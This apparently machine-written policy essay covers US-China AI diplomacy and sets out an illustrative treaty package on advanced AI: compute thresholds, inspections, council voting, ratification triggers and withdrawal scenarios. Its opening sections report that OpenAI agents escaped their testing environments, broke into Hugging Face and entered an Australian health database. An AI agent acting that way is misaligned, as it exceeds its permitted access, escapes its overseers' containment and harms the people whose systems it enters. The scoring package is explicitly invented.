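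The disagreement between the United States and China was clearer at the UN Security Council on 23 September, in its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) found that each country saw the other as the problem.

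### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official American and Chinese delegations discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Xiao (2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*) finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another official dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start one.

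China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so AI already shares a negotiating channel with tariffs. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes otherwise nearly identical wording from both governments. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

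The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), records Xi's call to keep AI "always" under human control, but no agreement on military decisions. Outsiders would also struggle to check such a promise, since they cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

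Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the issues Trump and Xi left open. The two are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process".

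### The case for including every state

AI can harm countries that have no part in building it. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would give Australia no say over the rules meant to prevent such incidents. AI development may also not stay concentrated in a few countries. As computing power and models spread, an agreement will need states that have no frontier systems today. Those states may resist rules they did not help to write, as developing countries did after the Uruguay Round.

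Supporters of a universal agreement can point to the Paris Agreement, which nearly every state joined because each could choose its own target. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that a similar agreement on AI could show that diplomacy between rivals is still possible. It also warns that states may hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. Countries can state their emissions targets in a common unit, but AI safety has no accepted equivalent.

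Wider participation can also dilute the focus of talks. The AI summits that Britain began in 2023 have grown, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) counts the Paris and Delhi meetings as evidence of rising engagement. Leicht reads the same growth differently, because the British focus on safety disappeared as more governments took an interest.

### The case for starting with the main AI powers

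An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the world's largest AI supercomputers, and Russia could not veto it as it can in the weapons talks. The two governments took four months to go from agreeing to talk to announcing an incident channel. They could adapt the reciprocal inspections of the START treaties, under which each side admitted the other's inspectors because it wanted the same access. Both also have a reason to act, whatever they think of each other. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that each wants to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders.

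Other states could join an AI agreement later. They would have a reason to accept its rules if members shared chips, models or safety tools only with one another.

The weak point is the order in which states would join. The model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom begins with the most eager states, but for AI the two states that have to start are rivals, and one of them opposes international rules. Willing countries could start without them, but they would hold little of the computing power. Later members would also have to accept terms written by two governments, and the quarrel over the Copenhagen Accord shows that states left out of the drafting can object.

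### Has American policy closed off both?

Leicht, a sceptic, thinks the argument between these two approaches hardly matters because the United States will accept neither. In his view, the country gains little from AI treaties, checking compliance would expose its secrets, and no agreement on frontier models means much without American participation. He expects narrow deals that leaders make in a hurry after something has gone wrong. His examples are the naval treaty of 1922, which followed an arms race that Britain could no longer afford, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. He wants researchers to prepare short, separable proposals for such moments.

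American statements in 2026, including Kratsios's warning, support much of this. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That leaves little hope of a binding universal treaty under this administration. A binding agreement with China also faces a domestic obstacle, because Washington cannot promise Beijing that American companies will submit their models for testing while testing is voluntary.

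American policy has not clearly ruled out a small agreement. The two leaders agreed to talk in May, two months before the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, so they did not need that crisis to bring them together. The June embargo also showed that the US government can compel a company overnight and can limit frontier models, at least through export law. But its policy on using that power changed within 18 days, and China would have to allow for such changes in any bargain. The United States also left the Iran agreement in 2018, two years after it took effect, although Iran was still complying.

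## Building a package for an agreement on advanced AI

Researchers have written several proposals for an AI treaty. These proposals describe in detail what to forbid and how to check compliance, but mostly leave open what would persuade a reluctant state to sign.

### Four published proposals

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff believe that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles that the United States and China would adopt first. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times as many, so the ban would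 halt development at the frontier. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whichever country it was in. Owners would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored building. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder treaty that would let development continue on conditions. Governments' AI safety institutes, which test new models, would set a threshold of training computation and audit every model above it. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state where the developer worked would have to make the developer pause. The review also collects researchers' suggestions for such a threshold, which range from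 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Two proposals from 2026 assume that an agreement has been reached. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses how limits on frontier AI should end. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, all AI research becomes public, and each power can destroy the other's computing hardware.

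| Proposal | Members | What would bring other states in | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | US and China first, then as many as possible | Only members may run large clusters of AI chips | MIRI's summary of the articles gives no condition |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Must include the US and China | Trade advantages and a share of AI's benefits | No number of ratifications |
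| Finke | Assumes NATO's members and China | Pressure from the first members | Assumes it has happened |
| Larsen and colleagues | US and China, then the world | Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders | 2029, in the scenario |

Critics of the *AI 2040* plan think it leaves out the politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal because it has no real procedure for making decisions. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia treats the host countries as convenient locations. The MIRI draft has a decision procedure, but only the United States and China take part in it. They form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and an amendment binds every member once both agree to it. Other members may suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore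 them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and offer it as an end goal.

### Eight issues in four parts

The package that follows is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its points, seats and dates are invented. It covers eight issues in four parts:

- early warning, which means shared testing of new models and reports on incidents
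- limits, which means risk thresholds, restrictions on dangerous development, and inspection
- supply, which means rules on exporting chips, with steady exports of rare earths in return
- access, which means computing power for states that lack it and help in building up skills

The package's limits follow the conditional treaty, since neither AI power is close to accepting a halt. The industry has also moved a little in this direction. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on limits that could loosen over time, and prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The weakness of this approach is testing. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so inspectors would sometimes let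 a run go ahead on incomplete evidence.

Some researchers would use several treaties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the MIRI draft, expects different treaties to cover different parts of the draft. Another proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review is a broad framework convention that sets out at the start its later protocols and the timetable for negotiating them. Both approaches would let states join only the parts they like, as they did with the four sea conventions of 1958. The illustrative package is therefore a single agreement that allows no reservations.

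### What each group wants and could give

American aims are hard to determine. President Trump said in September that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). But Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that his administration still works with others on cybersecurity and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On chips, Fudan University's analysis of the May summit describes Washington as torn between protecting its lead and selling abroad.

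Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the whole economy and are not aiming for human-level general AI. If that is right, China would give up less than the United States by accepting a limit on the largest training runs.

Middle powers have few commitments they can trade. Signing the Council of Europe's AI treaty gave them no duties specific to the most capable general models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Some can also choose between suppliers of chips and cloud services. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that the United States has limited time to build partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because China is improving its own chips and expanding its cloud services.

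States without frontier AI want a say in the technology and a share of its benefits. Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that most states have had little say in it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that leaders at the General Assembly in September called for capacity-building as well as for pacing AI development.

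| Group | Wants | Could give |
|---|---|---|
| United States | To keep its lead and stay safe from cyberattack, according to Perry World House | Second-tier chips, which its companies want to sell, according to Fudan University |
| China | AI throughout its economy, according to Chan | Assumption: steady rare earth exports, and inspection if the US accepts it too |
| EU and middle powers | Assumption: binding safety rules and a reliable supply of chips | Assumption: money, and a market closed to models that fail the shared tests |
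| States without frontier AI | A say in the rules, as Guterres put it in Xinhua's report | Assumption: inspection of data centres on their soil, and reports on chips passing through their ports |

### What to leave out

Autonomous weapons should stay out of the package. They already have a forum in Geneva, where Russia has a veto, and including them would bring Russia into the package talks. Guterres has also called separately for a framework on AI risks and a binding instrument on weapons. The American and Chinese presidents have their own track for military AI, although neither government has explained how the presidents' November promise to keep humans involved would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

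If the limits covered only civilian developers, a company could move a training run that had failed its audit to a defence ministry. Scholefield and colleagues therefore want their treaty to cover models built for military use. The package would do the same, but would leave the use of those models in war to other talks.

The package should also leave out bias, privacy and misinformation, because the Trump administration has attacked international coordination on them. The European Union would regret this, but it can keep enforcing its own law on all three.

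### Adding up the package

The points compare each part with having no agreement.

| Part | United States | China | EU and middle powers | States without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Limits | −2 | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Supply | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Whole package | +1 | +2 | +4 | +2 |

The limits prevent the AI powers from doing some development they would otherwise do. They also burden states without frontier AI, which would have to declare their chips and admit inspectors. A single university could own enough chips to fall under the rules.

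### The decision rule and its backstop

A council of 18 members would run the agreement. The United States and China would form one group, eight chip suppliers and middle powers a second, and eight states without frontier AI a third. The council would seek consensus for 30 days and then vote by group, much as the Seabed Authority's council does.

| Decision | Rule if consensus fails | Can one AI power block it? |
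|---|---|---|
| Raising a limit or changing a chip rule | A majority in all three groups | Yes |
| Test methods, incident forms, new members | A majority in any two groups | No |
| Inspecting a suspected site | It goes ahead unless two groups vote to stop it | No |

A majority in a group of two requires both members, so either AI power can block a decision of the first kind. Four of the eight members in either of the other groups can also block it, because a majority there takes five votes.

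The rule on inspections departs furthest from the MIRI draft, under which a short-notice inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore stop an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each of the two run its own intelligence effort against the other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they otherwise take as their model for such inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The AI powers would resist that rule because they have more secrets to protect. A limit on the number of inspections might persuade them to accept it, and the MIRI draft already sets a limit of 20 a year for each country.

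### Who writes the text

Negotiators could begin from the MIRI draft's articles on definitions and inspection, which come with precedents and commentary. They would need a chair from a country that neither AI power distrusts, as the law of the sea conference had in Singapore's ambassador. The chair would send each version to every delegation at the same time, since the Danish draft failed at Copenhagen partly because most governments learned of it from a newspaper.

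The technical annexes need different authors. Scholefield and colleagues propose that the safety institutes set the thresholds. In 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did the work of one. China would have to designate an official institute before the talks began, or its negotiators could later reject the annexes as foreign work.

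### If one AI power objects

A chair can overrule a state whose cooperation the others don't need, as Mexico's foreign minister overruled Bolivia at Cancún. No chair can do that to the United States or China in talks on advanced AI. If either objects, the chair can only change the package, using the points to see which parts can be dropped.

| Part removed | United States | China | EU and middle powers | States without frontier AI |
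|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Limits | +3 | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Supply | −1 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Access | +2 | +3 | +5 | −1 |

The limits are the only part the negotiators could drop while still leaving every group better off than with no agreement, and three of the four groups would prefer the package without them. This is the main weakness of the design, and similar pressure stripped the text on autonomous weapons in November. Trades can compensate the AI powers for accepting limits without making them want limits.

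A serious accident could change the American score for limits from, say, −2 to +1. Dropping the limits would then leave the United States worse off, at +3 instead of +4. So if one power objects to the limits, the chair should try to keep the thresholds, audit rules and inspection procedures in the text but suspend them until both powers agree to start. The wording would then be ready after an accident, when the two governments would have little time to negotiate it.

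### Which ratifications bring it into force

The Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including three from the organisation's members, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This rule allows a quick start, but the treaty could begin without any of the states that build the most powerful systems.

The package would take effect in two stages. Shared testing among members and training for officials would start after 30 ratifications. The other provisions would take effect once members held more than 85 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. The United States has roughly 75 percent of it, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. Members could hold at most 85 percent without China and 25 percent without the United States, so both would have to join before the second stage could begin, though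 the treaty would name neither. The treaty would fix the shares on the day it opened for signature, as Kyoto fixed its emission shares at 1990, so that no state could change the total by building more supercomputers.

Whichever of the two ratified last could demand more, as Russia did over Kyoto. They could avoid this by exchanging ratifications on the same day, as Washington and Moscow did with their nuclear arms treaties.

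Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but couldn't ratify an AI agreement, because China doesn't accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is also outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could do the same under the AI agreement.

### What members would get

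Scholefield and colleagues think trade and benefit-sharing are the most promising ways to attract members. Under one proposal they review, an international body would certify states that meet safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Such a club needs both suppliers to join. For the middle-sized country in the earlier example, joining is worth 5 points if its access to American chips and models is secure. If Chinese companies will sell it equipment worth 6 points without conditions, it stays out. The second trigger addresses this problem because the chip rules start only when both powers have joined.

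Members would also need protection from their suppliers. The US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models overnight in June, so the package would bar either power from cutting off a member that keeps the rules, unless the council approved it and the member had six months' notice. In return, members could not resell chips to outsiders.

For states without frontier AI, access would mainly mean time on large computers rather than chips of their own. The United States and China together hold 90 percent of the world's capacity on such machines. If each set aside 2 percent of its share, that would be 1.8 percent of the world total, nearly a fifth of what all other countries have. The machines would be monitored, so sharing them would not weaken the limits.

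### Changing the rules without reopening the deal

A fixed computation threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could in three years produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. They would slow this by banning research into such improvements. Their draft also lets the head of its technical body tighten a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve, so either can restore the old threshold by refusing.

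Under the package, the threshold for audits would fall to a third of its previous level each year unless a majority in all three groups voted to stop it. A country that objected to stricter rules would have to persuade others, whereas under the MIRI draft it could simply refuse. Governments have accepted a similar rule in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties can tighten the controls on listed chemicals by a vote that binds every party. The AI powers might fear a cut that went too far, so each could delay one cut by six months.

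Other changes would be slower. Amendments to the main text would bind only the states that accepted them, and members would hold a full review every two years. Published proposals range from a review every three years, in the MIRI draft, to one suggestion to revise thresholds every couple of months.

### What to sign first

If the talks stall, negotiators should sign the part on early warning first, because all four groups gain from it and the United States and China have already made a start with their incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries also planned another round of talks by November.

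In MIRI's staged plan, by Scher and colleagues, the two presidents begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Secure channels come in the second stage, along with yearly confidential reports on the most dangerous systems and advance notice of large training runs. Washington and Beijing have instead started on the channel without the promise. A short agreement could add what the channel lacks, which is a definition of an incident (for instance, an AI agent entering a system it has no permission to enter), a 72-hour deadline for reports and a list of the offices that must answer.

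If early warning is signed first and enters into force, neither the United States nor China has a reason to agree to the other three parts, which together are worth −1 to the United States and 0 to China. The EU gets 2 points from early warning and 4 from the whole package, and states without frontier AI get 1 and 2. Both should agree to split the package only if they think the whole has less than an even chance of being agreed. They could also ask for the early agreement to lapse after three years if the rest is not in force, similar to the clause WTO members put in their agreement on fishing subsidies. As the deadline approached, the United States would have to choose between 1 point for the whole package and nothing.

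### One AI power leaves after a change of government

Suppose the agreement takes effect in 2028, and a new American president takes office in January 2029 who thinks the limits are twice as bad for the United States as the previous president thought. The American score for the limits falls from −2 to −4, the American total falls from 1 to −1, and the president gives notice of withdrawal.

Published proposals differ on how long that notice should be. The MIRI draft sets 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of chips. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a large data centre took about that long, and a state that saw an outsider catching up would need to respond in time. At the doubling rate the UN's scientific panel estimates, the tasks that AI agents outside the agreement could do would become three to eight times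 as long during a 12-month notice period, and at most twice as long during a four-month one.

The duty to hand over chips would probably fail in this case. A country with three quarters of the world's largest AI computing capacity would be unlikely to give it up when leaving the agreement, and nobody could force it to. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each power shut down the other's chips, but a new president might see those as a reason to leave sooner. Friedman makes a related objection to the *AI 2040* plan, that hardware built to be easy to destroy could tempt a rival to strike first in a crisis.

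Three cheaper measures might help:

1. American negotiators could send the agreement to both houses of Congress for approval by ordinary majorities, as they did with the WTO agreements. Its testing rules would then be American law, and companies would have to follow them until Congress repealed them, even if the president left the treaty.
2. Other members could raise the cost of leaving. If the EU admitted only models from member states, and losing that market cost the United States 2 points, staying at −1 would beat leaving at −2. The United States could retaliate with tariffs, so the EU would need Japan, Britain and others to do the same.
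3. The limits could be suspended for China when the United States left, and resume if it came back. Return should take 30 days, as it did under the Paris Agreement in 2021.

Finke would also begin with a fixed term, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for loosening the limits. If the term ended just after an American election, a sceptical president could let the agreement lapse without having to withdraw. A four-year first term starting in 2028 would at least force the new government to withdraw openly if it wanted to leave. A fixed term would also give developers a date to prepare for, as Finke acknowledges.

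Even with these measures, the limits would not last long without one of the AI powers, but early warning might. If the United States left, China, the EU and the rest could go on sharing test methods, and American companies could keep sending incident reports, as the signers of the Paris Call promised to do without any treaty.

### A bloc refuses a text that offers no access

Now suppose the two AI powers drop the access part to save money. Each gains a point, but the total for states without frontier AI falls from +2 to −1. Sixty of those states announce that they will not join a consensus on the text, as African trade ministers did at Seattle.

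If the powers went ahead without the sixty, developers could move training runs to data centres in countries outside the agreement. If this made the limits worth 2 points less to everyone inside, the United States would end up with 0, China with +1 and the EU group with +3. Restoring access would give them +1, +2 and +4, so each would do better by restoring it.

The powers might threaten the bloc instead. Under the MIRI draft, states outside the agreement may not run large clusters of AI chips. If a state lost 3 points by being cut off, it would rather join at −1. The United States and the European Community closed the Uruguay Round this way, and the United States would again save a point by doing so. But a member that joined under threat would still have to check chips at its ports and admit inspectors, and it could do both badly. The threat also fails as soon as either power sells to outsiders.

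The bloc should ask for specific amounts of computing time and money rather than "capacity-building", because it could then check whether the powers had kept their promise. It should also ask early, because until the two powers have ratified, they need other states' signatures to show that the limits would not simply push training elsewhere. Once both have ratified and chips go only to members, a state that holds out has much less to bargain with.
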